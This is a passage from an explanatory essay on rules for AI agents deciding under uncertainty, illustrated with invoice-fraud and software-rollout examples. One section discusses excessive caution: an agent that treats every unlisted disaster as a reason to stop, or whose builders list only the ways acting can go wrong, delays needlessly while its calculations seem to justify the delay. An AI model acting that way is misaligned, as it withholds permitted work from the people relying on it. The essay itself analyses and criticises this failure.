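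Bounds on single claims can leave out part of what the agent knows. In the urn, the probabilities of black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but they sum to 2/3 under every member of the set. Bet IV, which wins on either colour, therefore has known odds even though neither colour does on its own.

### Rules that always choose

With a credal set, each act has a range of expected costs, where L(a, p) denotes the expected cost of act a at probability p. If p is the probability that the account is genuine, paying has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − p). This falls from 20 to 1 as p rises from 0.80 to 0.99, while a referral costs 5 throughout. Theorists disagree about how to use the range to choose an act.

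**Maxmin expected utility.** Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for this rule in 1989. The agent picks the act whose worst expected utility over the set is highest. In terms of cost, it minimizes the largest value of L(a, p) over the set. Paying could cost 20 and referring costs 5, so the agent refers. In the urn, the worst chances are 1/3 for bet I, 0 for II, 1/3 for III and 2/3 for IV, so the agent prefers I to II and IV to III, which is the common pattern. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened Savage's axioms to allow a preference for hedging. For example, someone who finds black and yellow equally attractive may still prefer to let a coin pick the colour, because that gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

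"Worst" here means the worst probability in the set, a much milder standard than the worst outcome. An agent that considered only the worst outcome would score paying at 100 and would never pay without certainty. For the invoice, maxmin applies the earlier threshold to the lower probability, so the agent pays if that probability is at least 0.95. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) gives the same rule for language models. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −κ and abstaining 0, the model should answer when the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). Compared with referring the invoice, paying the right account saves 5 and paying the wrong one loses 95, so κ is 19 and the threshold is again 0.95.

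The obvious objection to maxmin is that it uses only the bottom of the range. Ellsberg's own rule combines the worst case with the agent's best estimate, giving the estimate a weight ρ that represents confidence in it. With an estimate of 0.96, paying scores 4ρ + 20(1 − ρ), which is below 5 only if ρ is above 15/16. So this agent also refers unless it trusts its estimate almost completely.

**Minimax regret.** Savage proposed choosing the act whose largest possible regret is smallest, and policy analysts apply a similar test across scenarios. With a credal set, the regret of an act a at p is its expected cost minus that of the best act at p, or L(a, p) − min L(b, p), where b runs over all the acts. At 0.80 referring is the better act, so paying has a regret of 20 − 5 = 15. At 0.99 paying is better, so referring has a regret of 5 − 1 = 4. The largest regret is 15 for paying and 4 for referring,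 so the agent refers.

Minimax regret and maxmin can lead to different choices. If the interval were 0.93 to 0.999, paying could cost as much as 7, so a maxmin agent would still refer. But the largest regret would be 2 from paying and 4.9 from referring, so a minimax-regret agent would pay. Minimax regret doesn't explain the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn, because the largest regret is 1/3 of the prize for every bet.

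**The Hurwicz rule.** The economist Leonid Hurwicz gave some weight to the best case as well. If α is the weight on the worst case, paying scores 20α + 1 × (1 − α) = 1 + 19α, and the agent pays only if α is below 4/19, or about 0.21.

With these two acts, α in the Hurwicz rule plays the same role as the weight w on the bad base rate, and has the same cut-off. In general, α is not a weight on one particular distribution, because the worst case can be a different distribution for each act. In the urn, the worst case for bet II is that no ball is black, and for bet III it is that 60 are. Any α above 1/2 produces the common pattern, which no single probability can do. Someone with an α that high would also refer the invoice.

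**The smooth model.** Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published this alternative in 2005. It keeps weights on the distributions but transforms the expected costs before averaging them. In terms of cost, the agent minimizes the weighted average of ψ(L(a, p)), where ψ is an increasing function. If ψ is a straight line, the average depends only on the mean probability, so the agent treats state (b) as a plain 0.96, at an expected cost of 4, and pays. If ψ curves upwards, high expected costs get extra weight. Suppose ψ squares the cost. With the weights 16/19 and 3/19, paying in state (b) scores (16 × 1² + 3 × 20²)/19 = 64, the same as a certain cost of 8, so the agent refers. State (a) has only one rate, so the agent pays there whichever ψ it uses.

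The smooth model therefore distinguishes the two states even when the agent cannot look anything up. As ψ becomes more sharply curved, the model's choices approach those of maxmin. But the model requires the weights that the set was supposed to make unnecessary, and its choices are sensitive to them. With squared costs, for example, the agent refers once the weight on the bad rate exceeds about 0.06.

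The rules differ more clearly when, for a fee of 1, the agent can look up the base rate. It would then pay if the rate were 0.99, for a total expected cost of 2, and refer if it were 0.80, for a total of 6. Lower scores in the table are better, and the smooth scores are the equivalent certain costs.

| Rule | Pay | Refer | Look up first | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost at the mean | 4 | 5 | 2.63 | Look up |
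| Maxmin | 20 | 5 | 6 | Refer |
| Minimax regret | 15 | 4 | 1 | Look up |
| Hurwicz, α = 1/2 | 10.5 | 5 | 4 | Look up |
| Smooth, squared costs | 8 | 5 | 3.01 | Look up |

A maxmin agent refers the invoice without looking up the rate, however small the fee, because in the worst case it would pay the fee and still have to refer the invoice. This is a serious drawback in an agent that ought to check things. It arises because the agent judges the whole plan by its worst case, and the other rules in the table avoid it here.

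### Rules that can leave several acts open

Other rules only remove acts that the agent has good reason to reject. They need not end with a single act.

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an act if it has the lowest expected cost under at least one distribution in the set, that is, if for some p in the set, L(a, p) ≤ L(b, p) for every alternative b. Paying has the lowest expected cost when p is above 0.95, and referring does when p is below 0.95. The interval contains values on both sides of 0.95, so the rule permits both acts.

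Maximality removes an act a only if a single alternative b has a lower expected loss under every distribution, that is, L(b, p) < L(a, p) for all p. Referring does not have the lower expected loss at 0.99, and paying does not have it at 0.80, so both acts stay again.

Interval dominance compares only the ends of each act's range of expected costs. It removes an act if some alternative's highest expected cost is below that act's lowest. Paying has an expected cost between 1 and 20, and referring always has an expected cost of 5, so neither act is removed.

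With only two acts, E-admissibility and maximality always permit the same ones. Suppose the agent has two more ways to pay. An insured transfer costs 3 and halves the loss from a wrong payment, so its expected cost is 3 + 50 × (1 − p). A courier transfer is an ordinary payment with an extra fee of 2 that brings no benefit.

| Act | Expected cost | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance |
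| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | 1 to 20 | Open | Open | Open |
| Refer | 5 | Open | Open | Open |
| Insured transfer | 3.5 to 13 | Removed | Open | Open |
| Courier transfer | 3 to 22 | Removed | Removed | Open |

E-admissibility removes the insured transfer because it is not the cheapest act at any p. But the insured transfer beats paying when p is low and beats referring when p is high, so no single alternative is always better. A cautious finance manager might well like it, which is an argument for maximality. Interval dominance is crude. It keeps the courier transfer, even though paying directly always costs 2 less, because the two cost ranges overlap. But it needs only the upper and lower bounds, whereas the other two rules need the whole set. Manchingal and colleagues use it for that reason and call it the most conservative of the standard rules.

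E-admissibility also answers Raiffa's coin argument. In the urn problem, Levi finds that either bet in each pair is permissible. An agent may then use a secondary test, such as security (the best worst case), which selects I and IV. But the agent does not prefer I to II in the sense that Raiffa's argument requires, so it need not prefer plan A. If both choices are offered as one package, the secondary test no longer favours the common pattern of I and IV, because taking I and IV guarantees $100 and so does taking II and III.

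### Acting when the evidence does not decide

An open result is useful because it lets an agent recognize that the evidence does not settle the choice, which is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent would refer if it learned that referrals now cost 4.99. An agent with the interval from 0.80 to 0.99 would still find both acts open, because the small saving has no bearing on whether one notice in five is forged or one in a hundred. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argued that an agent forced to rank every pair of acts is "not giving evidence its due".

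An agent can use this signal to decide what to look for. In state (a), paying is already the only act left, but in state (b), the agent can narrow its options to one act by looking up the base rate, whichever answer it gets. A single averaged probability of 0.96 doesn't provide this signal, although a full distribution over the base rates could. Critics object that agents using sets may turn down pairs of bets that together guarantee a profit, and that new evidence can widen a set.

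The agent must still act when the set of probabilities doesn't settle which option is best. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley dropped the assumption that people can rank every pair of options and added a rule of inertia: keep the status quo s unless some alternative a is better under every distribution p in the set, meaning L(a, p) < L(s, p) for every p. He intended this as a precise version of Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. If company practice is to refer every change of bank details, the agent keeps referring, because paying would cost 20 at a probability of 0.80.

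Now suppose the accounts system pays every invoice at midnight unless the agent stops it, so that paying is the status quo. Referring the invoice is not better under every distribution, since paying costs only 1 at a probability of 0.99. The agent therefore lets the payment go through, even though the evidence and the costs are the same as before. Inertia is safe only if the default is safe, and a programmer may have set the default without considering fraud.

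An agent that follows inertia will still give up a default that is certain to be worse than an alternative. If the supplier will stop deliveries while the invoice is unpaid, waiting costs 60. Paying costs at most 20 and referring costs 5, so both are better than waiting under every distribution. The agent must then pay or refer, but inertia doesn't determine which. The dangerous defaults are those that are harmful under only some distributions.

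Since 2013, the decision theorist Brian Hill has developed an account in which an agent holds a nested series of sets of probabilities, and the stakes of a decision determine which set it uses. Higher stakes require more confidence, and therefore a wider set. If the same act is best under every probability in that set, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent lacks the confidence the decision requires and may defer it.

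This example shows what Hill's account adds to a table of costs. For a small invoice, let a wrong payment cost 10 and a referral 0.5. For a large one, let them cost 1,000 and 50. The threshold for paying is 0.95 in both cases, so an agent with a single probability of 0.96 pays both. Suppose Hill's account calls for the set from 0.955 to 0.97 for the small invoice. The expected cost of paying is then at most 0.45, and the agent pays. If the account calls for the set from 0.80 to 0.99 for the large invoice, the expected cost of paying is between 10 and 200. Some probabilities in the set then favour paying and others favour referral, so the agent may hand the decision over. Many companies similarly have sign-off limits that rise with the amount. In this example both costs grow by the same factor, so larger losses alone would not change the decision of an agent with a single probability, though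 a defender of that approach would say they explain the companies' limits.

A harmful default is also a problem for Hill's account, even though that account does not privilege the status quo. In the example of the large invoice and the midnight payment run, the agent isn't confident enough to pay, but by the same standard it isn't confident enough to stop the payment. If it defers to a finance manager who is asleep, the payment goes out at midnight.

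When an agent cannot defer, Hill says it can either rely only on the beliefs it holds with enough confidence for the stakes or follow its hunches. If it takes the worst case in the wide set, it stops the payment, because letting it through has an expected cost of 200 and stopping it costs 50. If it follows a hunch of 0.96, it lets the payment through at an expected cost of 40. The agent's builder therefore has to choose between caution and hunches in advance, and list waiting as an act with its own costs.

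### Where the set comes from

So far we have taken the interval from 0.80 to 0.99 as given. In practice, someone has to produce it, and writers on decision rules often don't explain how.

Sometimes the evidence determines the set completely, as the number of red balls and the total do in the urn example. It also does so when an agent knows the probability of each of two claims but not how they are related. If the claims have probabilities x and y, the probability that both are true lies between x + y − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of x and y. Suppose a payment goes wrong if either the account or the amount is wrong, and each is right with probability 0.96. The probability that both are right is then between 0.92 and 0.96. The expected cost of paying is between 4 and 8, and a referral costs 5, so the set alone does not settle which to choose. If each claim has probability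 0.98 instead, the range is 0.96 to 0.98. The expected cost of paying is then at most 4, and the agent should pay under every rule based on the set. The bounds also cover the earlier example of two steps that depend on one coin toss. Each step has probability 1/2, so the task succeeds with a probability between 0 and 1/2, and the two versions of the example give those two values.

For most claims, an agent has no such formula. Manchingal and colleagues build the set from several versions of one language model. They train five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model, on the same data but with different settings and random resamples. Each version assigns a probability to each candidate answer. The credal set contains the five distributions and all mixtures of them, so an answer's lower probability is the smallest of its five probabilities and its upper probability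 is the largest. The model gives an answer only if interval dominance removes all the others.

This method is workable, but the width of the intervals depends on the builder's choices. Adding another version can widen the intervals but never narrow them. On multiple-choice questions, the intervals contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 confidence bands. Most of the misses were in the most confident bands, where the five versions agreed more than they should have. The team acknowledges that the sets tend to be too narrow and that all five versions can share a mistake from the underlying model. In the invoice case, five versions trained on records from before the fraudsters got better tools might all give 0.96. The interval would then be a single point, and the agent would pay the invoice with no sign that anything was unresolved.

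If an agent starts with the widest possible set of probabilities, from 0 to 1, evidence never shrinks it. Members that start at 0 or 1 stay there after any result, and the members in between still fill the gap. Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and suggested starting with a set close to the widest one.

Suppose the agent starts with a range of 0.05 to 0.95 and uses independent fraud checks that are each right nine times in ten. One clean result raises the lower probability to 0.32, two raise it to 0.81 and three raise it to 0.97, which is enough for a maxmin agent to pay. An agent that starts with 0.01 to 0.99 would need a fourth clean result. Few people could say why 0.05 is a better starting point than 0.01, so this choice is about as arbitrary as the weights were.

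An interval's width is also hard to interpret, because a wide interval does not always mean that evidence is scarce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave an agent with a wide interval. States (c) and (d) could therefore produce the same interval, although they need different checks.

A builder also cannot easily train an agent to report probability intervals of the right width. Single probabilities have strictly proper scoring rules, which grade forecasts so that a forecaster expects the best grade only by reporting its actual belief. One such rule penalizes a forecast by the square of the gap between it and the outcome. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use a theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showing that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise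 probabilities. If a builder rewards an agent only for intervals that contain the true frequency, the agent can earn the reward by reporting 0 to 1 every time. If the builder adds a penalty for width, the widths the agent reports will depend partly on the size of the penalty.

This matters more when an end of the interval is close to a probability at which the decision changes. For the invoice, changing the lower probability from 0.80 to 0.75 or 0.90 would not change the results of maxmin, E-admissibility or maximality for paying and referring. Near 0.95, the difficulty is as great as before, because an agent that cannot justify choosing 0.96 rather than 0.94 as its probability will find it no easier to justify that choice for its lower bound.

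## The case for robust choice under deep uncertainty

An agent that cannot justify a precise probability or interval can still work out which plan would turn out acceptably even if its estimates are wrong. Supporters of robust choice think this is more useful than seeking a precise probability or interval when the model, the probabilities and the list of outcomes are all in doubt. An agent that chooses this way needs a record of the conditions under which each plan fails, but often doesn't need a probability for each claim.

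### Grades of uncertainty

Policy analysts grade uncertainty by how much a decision-maker can say about the future. Marchau and colleagues, introducing a book on decisions under deep uncertainty, describe a scale that Walker and colleagues published in 2003. It has four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance, with the last divided in two:

| Level | What the decision-maker has | Usual approach | In the invoice case |
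| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One clear future, much like the past | Vary the inputs slightly and see whether the answer changes | A supplier with the same account for ten years |
| 2 | Several futures with probabilities | Compare expected outcomes | State (a) |
| 3 | A few plausible futures without probabilities | Choose a plan that does well in most of them | State (b) without the weights |
| 4a | Many plausible futures and competing models | Prepare, monitor and adapt | New forging tools, on which the security staff disagree |
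| 4b | Only the knowledge that something is missing | Prepare, monitor and adapt | A kind of fraud nobody has thought of |

The level of uncertainty in a single problem can differ for outside events, the system's response, the outcomes, and how much each outcome matters. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* counts disagreement over how to value the outcomes alone as deep uncertainty, so by its definition a company can face deep uncertainty even if its managers agree on every probability.

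The science-policy researcher Andy Stirling classifies the same situations by whether there is a sound basis for the probabilities and whether people agree on the possibilities.

| | Possibilities agreed | Possibilities in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Probabilities well founded** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities in doubt** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

The word "ambiguity" can mislead here because economists since Ellsberg have used it to mean not knowing which probability applies, which is labelled "uncertainty" in this grid. Stirling's *Keep It Complex* (2010) uses "ambiguity" for disagreement among experts over which options, outcomes or harms to consider. If the finance team counts a late payment as harm and the security team doesn't, better fraud statistics won't settle the disagreement.

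Stirling's evidence that single figures can hide disagreements comes from 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, but results across the studies differed by several orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure from one study, though it doesn't show that people who choose robustly do better.

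### Testing plans against many futures

Methods for deep uncertainty take time, and Marchau and colleagues expect them to be worth the effort mainly when there are many possible plans and the system is too complex for experts to judge by intuition. They would add little for one invoice that an agent can only pay or refer. A software rollout is a better example of a decision that suits them.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the best-known method, robust decision making. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it as a cycle:

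1. The people involved agree on their goals, propose plans, and list what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model many times, each time with a different set of assumptions about the future.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the runs in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They weigh the plans against each other, or revise a plan to deal with its weak point and test it again. A revision often adds a trigger: something to monitor, and a change of course if it happens.

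Suppose an agent has to install an update to a company's accounting software on 1,000 machines. The update closes a security hole but may contain a fault. The agent could install it everywhere tonight, install it on 50 machines first and then on the rest if few of those 50 crash, or wait a month to see whether other companies have problems with it. The table gives an invented cost for each plan in each of four futures. The number in brackets is the regret, which is the extra cost compared with the best plan for that future.

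| Plan | Update works | Update crashes machines at once | Update slowly corrupts records | Update works; attackers exploit the old version | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everywhere tonight | 0 (0) | 80 (72) | 100 (85) | 0 (0) | 85 |
| 50 machines first | 4 (4) | 8 (0) | 90 (75) | 20 (20) | 75 |
| Wait a month | 15 (15) | 15 (7) | 15 (0) | 90 (90) | 90 |

The staged plan has the smallest maximum regret, but 75 is still high. It is that high because the agent is watching for crashes, and slow corruption doesn't cause any. So the agent adds a trigger. Every night it compares a sample of records with a backup, and it restores the old version if they disagree. Say this adds 3 to the cost in the other three futures and cuts the cost of slow corruption from 90 to 35. The revised plan then costs 7, 11, 35 and 23, and its largest regret is 23. It isn't the cheapest plan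 in any of the four futures, but if the company can bear a cost of up to 40, it is the only plan that is acceptable in all of them.

Real applications use far more futures. In an early one, the RAND team compared carbon taxes, subsidies for low-emission technology, both together, and neither, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. A search algorithm found 1,611 varied combinations of inputs that all reproduced the record from 1950 to 2000 but projected mid-century emissions that differed by up to a factor of ten. The combined policy was robust as measured by both the range of futures in which it did well and its largest regret. I think the strongest part of the case is that so many sets of assumptions fit the same fifty years of data, since a good fit to the past evidently did little to narrow the forecast.

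The company can still use probabilities at the end. If we ignore the attackers and assume that the two kinds of fault are equally likely, installing the update everywhere tonight has an expected cost of 90f, where f is the chance that the update is faulty. The revised staged plan has an expected cost of 7 + 16f, which is lower if f is above about 9%. A defender of the single probability can fairly point out that this is an expected-cost calculation, but the company makes it only after finding and repairing the worst weakness in the plan.

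### How large an error a plan can tolerate

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it can be before a plan becomes unacceptable. L(a, u) is the loss from plan a when the true value is u, and K is the largest acceptable loss. The robustness of a is the largest h such that L(a, u) ≤ K for every u within a distance h of the estimate û. The agent chooses the plan with the greatest robustness.

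In the invoice case, the estimated probability is 0.96. If the company can accept an expected cost of 10, paying remains acceptable until the probability drops to 0.90, so the estimate can be too high by up to 0.06. Referring is more robust because it costs 5 at any probability. But if the company can accept only 4.5, referring is never acceptable, while paying still tolerates an error of 0.005. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) regards this kind of reversal as sensible, because the right choice depends on what the decision-maker needs.

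Critics object that the method only examines values near the estimate. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* argues that the method's robustness model is a simple case of the older maximin rule, restricted to that region. Suppose an agent is configuring a server and estimates the peak load at 50 requests a second. Configuration A works from 20 to 80 requests, and configuration B works from 45 to 1,000. Around 50, A tolerates an error of 30 and B an error of only 5, so the agent chooses A. If the estimate had been 75, A would tolerate an error of 5 and B an error of 30, so the agent would choose B. If the true load is 300, only B works, but the calculation around 50 would not have shown this.

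This objection is hard to answer under deep uncertainty, where people distrust the starting estimate itself. Ben-Haim answers sceptics of robust strategies in general by arguing that these strategies are often good bets. He cites evidence that foraging animals and financial markets follow info-gap strategies in settings where competition should weed out bad bettors. But a foraging animal makes much the same choice thousands of times in surroundings to which its species has adapted, while an agent facing a new kind of update has no such history.

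### Gaps that more data will not fill

Sometimes the range of futures comes from gaps in the data. Suppose staff followed up 80% of past notices, found that 96% of those were genuine, and never learned whether the rest were. The overall share of genuine notices is at least 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.768, if all the rest were forged, and at most 0.768 + 0.2 = 0.968, if none were. Another 10,000 notices with the same rate of follow-up would not narrow this range. Econometricians call the share partially identified, meaning the data and credible assumptions confine it to a range.

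Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe polling from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that, within each demographic group, nonrespondents resemble respondents. Dominitz and Manski call this "incredible certitude". They prefer to assume a limit on how far respondents and nonrespondents differ, and to justify that limit using what is known about the setting.

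For the invoices, suppose the company can defend the assumption that the share of genuine notices among the unchecked ones is within 0.10 of the share among the checked ones. The share among the unchecked notices is then at least 0.86, and the overall share is between 0.94 and 0.968. Paying now costs between 3.2 and 6, so maxmin and minimax regret disagree again. A maxmin agent refers the invoice, while a minimax-regret agent pays it, because the largest regret is 1 from paying and 1.8 from referring. Without the assumption, the largest regret from paying would be 18.2, and the agent would refer the invoice under either rule.

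Manski defends minimax regret because an act's largest regret measures how far it can fall short of the best available act, whatever the truth turns out to be. He doesn't claim that it is the only reasonable rule. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he argues more broadly that a government can choose a policy without first accepting one of several theories that fit the data equally well. For example, it can compare a moderate climate policy with an aggressive one under each of those theories.

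Dominitz and Manski also doubt that AI systems based on machine learning will do better than humans at this kind of problem. They found that machine-learning researchers usually fill in missing data by assuming that it resembles the observed data, and found none who used partial identification. This criticism of the field's methods is weak evidence of what a language model can do when given the problem, since a model can calculate the bounds above as easily as an economist can. But neither can calculate from the checked notices whether the 0.10 limit is right, which is Dominitz and Manski's deeper point.

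### Agents that learn while allowing for the worst

A learning agent can apply the same caution to its evidence. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) studied a learner that knows its evidence is relevant but not how reliable it is. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and a single clue favours one of them. The clue may be worthless, perfect or anything in between. To minimize its largest expected error relative to someone who knows the clue's quality, the learner should raise the probability of the favoured hypothesis from 1/2 to 3/4. A maxmin learner would ignore the clue, since in the worst case it is worthless.

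If the source is at all informative, the minimax-regret learner eventually finds the truth, but slowly. After n clues, its error shrinks roughly as e^(−C√n), where C is a constant, while the error of a learner that knows the source's quality shrinks exponentially in n. The minimax-regret learner therefore needs four times as many clues to double the exponent, while the informed learner needs twice as many.

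An agent can make up for some of this slowness by asking for help. In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described an idealized agent that judges each plan by its worst result under any of the world models it still finds plausible. When this pessimistic estimate is poor, the agent defers to a mentor, who may be a person. It learns from what the mentor does and defers less over time. Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, provided that the true world is among the models it started with.

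Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is meant for agents in a world too complex for them to model exactly. The agent averages over possibilities where it has probabilities and assumes the worst case where it has none. The theory extends credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, by attaching a scale λ and a constant b to each distribution μ. The value of a plan with return f is the smallest λE_μ[f] + b in the set. When an observation rules out some branches of the future, the agent adds the value of those branches to b, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

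In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on bandits, which are simulated slot machines with several levers. In one test, an unknown process reset the odds every round, to between 0.3 and 0.7 for lever 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for lever 2. The agent always pulled lever 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if lever 1 paid more for a long time, because an opponent might be setting the odds to lure it into switching. The rival Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of odds, and some of them could do worse. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the permitted odds would also have pulled lever 2.

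The other test is more informative. One lever gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a "risky" world, the better lever also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
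| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The robust agent matched a Bayesian agent that had the right probability and did far better than one that was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, this protection raised its median regret about a hundredfold. A regret of 39.6 in a safe world equals the loss from pulling the worse lever 99 times. The test also used a very bad prior, 1% when the true probability was 99%, and a Bayesian agent that started at 50% might have come much closer to the robust agent's results. The programmers had also given the robust agent the information that traps of this kind could exist.

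### Futures that nobody listed

An agent can test a plan only against futures that somebody has described. Dominitz and Manski accept this limit, since decision theory requires a list of possible states in advance and so covers "known unknowns". Ben-Haim argues that no list can be complete, because people act on what they know and nobody can know today what they will discover tomorrow. For example, fraudsters who learn how a company screens its invoices will look for a method that the screening doesn't cover.

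The rollout table has a gap of this kind. The revised plan depends on being able to restore the old version. If the update converts the accounts database into a format that the old version cannot read, the agent cannot go back to that version, even if the nightly check works perfectly.

Adding a row or column for "something else" stops the agent from treating its list of futures as complete, but someone has to assign a loss to each plan in that extra future. If the loss is the same for every plan, the regrets for that future are all zero and the choice doesn't change. If the losses differ, someone must know which plans would do worse in an event that nobody has described.

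An unforeseen event will usually do less harm to a plan that can be undone. Stirling therefore recommends asking how reversible the effects of a choice are and how easily one could change direction later. Installing the update on 50 machines limits the damage from faults nobody has imagined. But the agent is assuming that the update can be undone, so it should practise restoring the old version on one machine before relying on that. Assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army, is a systematic way to check such assumptions. Planners look through a written plan for assumptions whose failure would ruin it, and ask which of them could fail. That would probably have exposed the database problem, because the plan depends on being able to go back, and planners can see that without predicting the future.

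Tripwires can also catch a problem before anyone understands it. An agent can halt the rollout if any of a hundred routine measurements moves outside its normal range. But it will miss harm that doesn't affect any of those measurements, as it missed slow corruption in the staged plan when it monitored only crashes. The remaining option is to ask someone, such as a database administrator, who may know about the file format and can then add the missing future to the list. Asking helps only if the person knows something the agent doesn't and has time to think about it.

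### The charge of excessive caution

Critics of the precautionary principle have long argued that a rule against acting without sufficient knowledge of possible harm would prohibit most clinical trials. Similarly, an AI agent that treats every unlisted disaster as a reason to stop would never install an update. Stirling (2016) replies that precaution is a way of steering innovation, and means taking the time to gather information and consider other options. But delay can also do harm. Ben-Haim also worries about paralysis, and quotes John Locke on the man who would not use his legs and sat still to perish "because he had no wings to fly".

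Robust choice doesn't have to favour delay. In the rollout table, waiting a month has the largest maximum regret, 90, because attackers may exploit the old version. Without that future, the largest regret from waiting falls to 15, lower than for any other plan, including the revised one at 20. So if an agent's builders list only the ways acting can go wrong, the agent will wait, and its calculations will appear to justify the delay.

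## The case for labelling claims as assumed, disputed or unverified

An agent can also record how it came to hold each claim and what checking is still missing, which is simpler than recording a probability or a loss. Supporters of status labels argue that the agent needs this record to choose its next step. A probability of 0.96 for the new bank details measures the amount of doubt but not its source, which could be a copied email that nobody checked or two records that contradict each other. Even if 0.96 is perfectly calibrated, an agent that stores nothing else has no information about how to resolve the remaining doubt.

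### What the labels mean

Builders use many sets of labels, but these five cover most cases:

| Label | When it applies | What is missing | Usual next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified | A check that does not rely on the claim's source has confirmed it, and the result is still current | Nothing that company policy requires | Use the claim |
| Assumed | Someone has decided to treat it as true for this task without adequate evidence | Evidence | Find out which actions depend on it, and test it before an important one |
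| Unverified | A source has stated it, and nobody has checked it | A check | Trace it to its origin and check it by another route |
| Disputed | Sources that the agent cannot dismiss contradict each other | A reason to prefer one source | Find out which source is current and reliable |
| Unknown | No source has given an answer | The answer itself | Look for it, or ask |

An unknown claim becomes unverified when a source gives an answer, or assumed when the agent needs an answer and adopts one. An unverified claim becomes verified if it passes an independent check, assumed if someone knowingly accepts it without a check, and disputed if a credible source contradicts it. When a check settles a dispute, the agent marks the claim it supports as verified and keeps the other as history. A verified claim becomes unverified again when its check expires or when a fact the check relied on turns out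 to be false. An unverified claim becomes unknown again if its only source withdraws it.

In state (c), the claim that the new account belongs to the supplier is unverified. If the agent finds the original email and the digits match, it has ruled out a copying error, but the claim is still unverified because it came from that email. Phoning the number in the email wouldn't help, since a fraudster could have supplied that too. The claim becomes verified once the supplier confirms it through the contact details already on file.

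In state (d), the claim is disputed, so the agent should find out when the supplier last updated the portal. If that was before the notice, the portal may be out of date. The claim then changes from disputed to unverified, because an outdated portal neither contradicts nor confirms the notice. If the supplier updated the portal after sending the notice and it still shows the old account, the claim is still disputed, and the finance manager should see both records.

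### Roots in logic and early AI

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* describes a four-valued logic that the logicians J. Michael Dunn and Nuel Belnap introduced in the 1970s. Belnap had in mind a computer that answers questions using reports from several sources. For each claim, the computer records whether any source has said it is true and whether any has said it is false, which gives four possible values: "told true", "told false", "both" and "neither". The account in state (d) is "both", because the notice supports it and the portal contradicts it.

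The computer treats "A and B" as told true if sources have affirmed both parts, and as told false if a source has denied at least one part. Suppose a payment is correct only if both the account and the amount are right. The table gives the value of "the payment is correct":

| | Amount: told true | Amount: both | Amount: neither | Amount: told false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Account: told true** | Told true | Both | Neither | Told false |
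| **Account: both** | Both | Both | Told false | Told false |
| **Account: neither** | Neither | Told false | Neither | Told false |
| **Account: told false** | Told false | Told false | Told false | Told false |

In one odd-looking entry, the payment counts as "told false" when sources disagree about the account and nobody has mentioned the amount. This follows from the rules, because a source has denied one of the two parts and no source has affirmed the other. But an agent that kept only this result would have no record that the account is disputed, so it should also keep the labels of the parts.

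Belnap's logic also prevents a contradiction from implying unrelated claims. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every claim, so two conflicting bank records would let the agent conclude that the finance manager had approved the payment.

Belnap's values can be ranked by truth, from "told false" up to "told true", or by information, from "neither" up to "both". State (d) ranks above state (c) by information because the agent has heard from two sources instead of one. A probability interval may not show this difference.

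Melvin Fitting's *Kleene's Logic, Generalized* describes two ways to merge reports. Under a consensus rule, the agent keeps only what the reports agree on, so one "true" and one "false" produce "neither". Under the other rule, it accepts every report, so the same two reports produce "both". Consensus would be a poor choice for the invoice, because the agent would lose the evidence of a conflict and might search for a report as if it had none.

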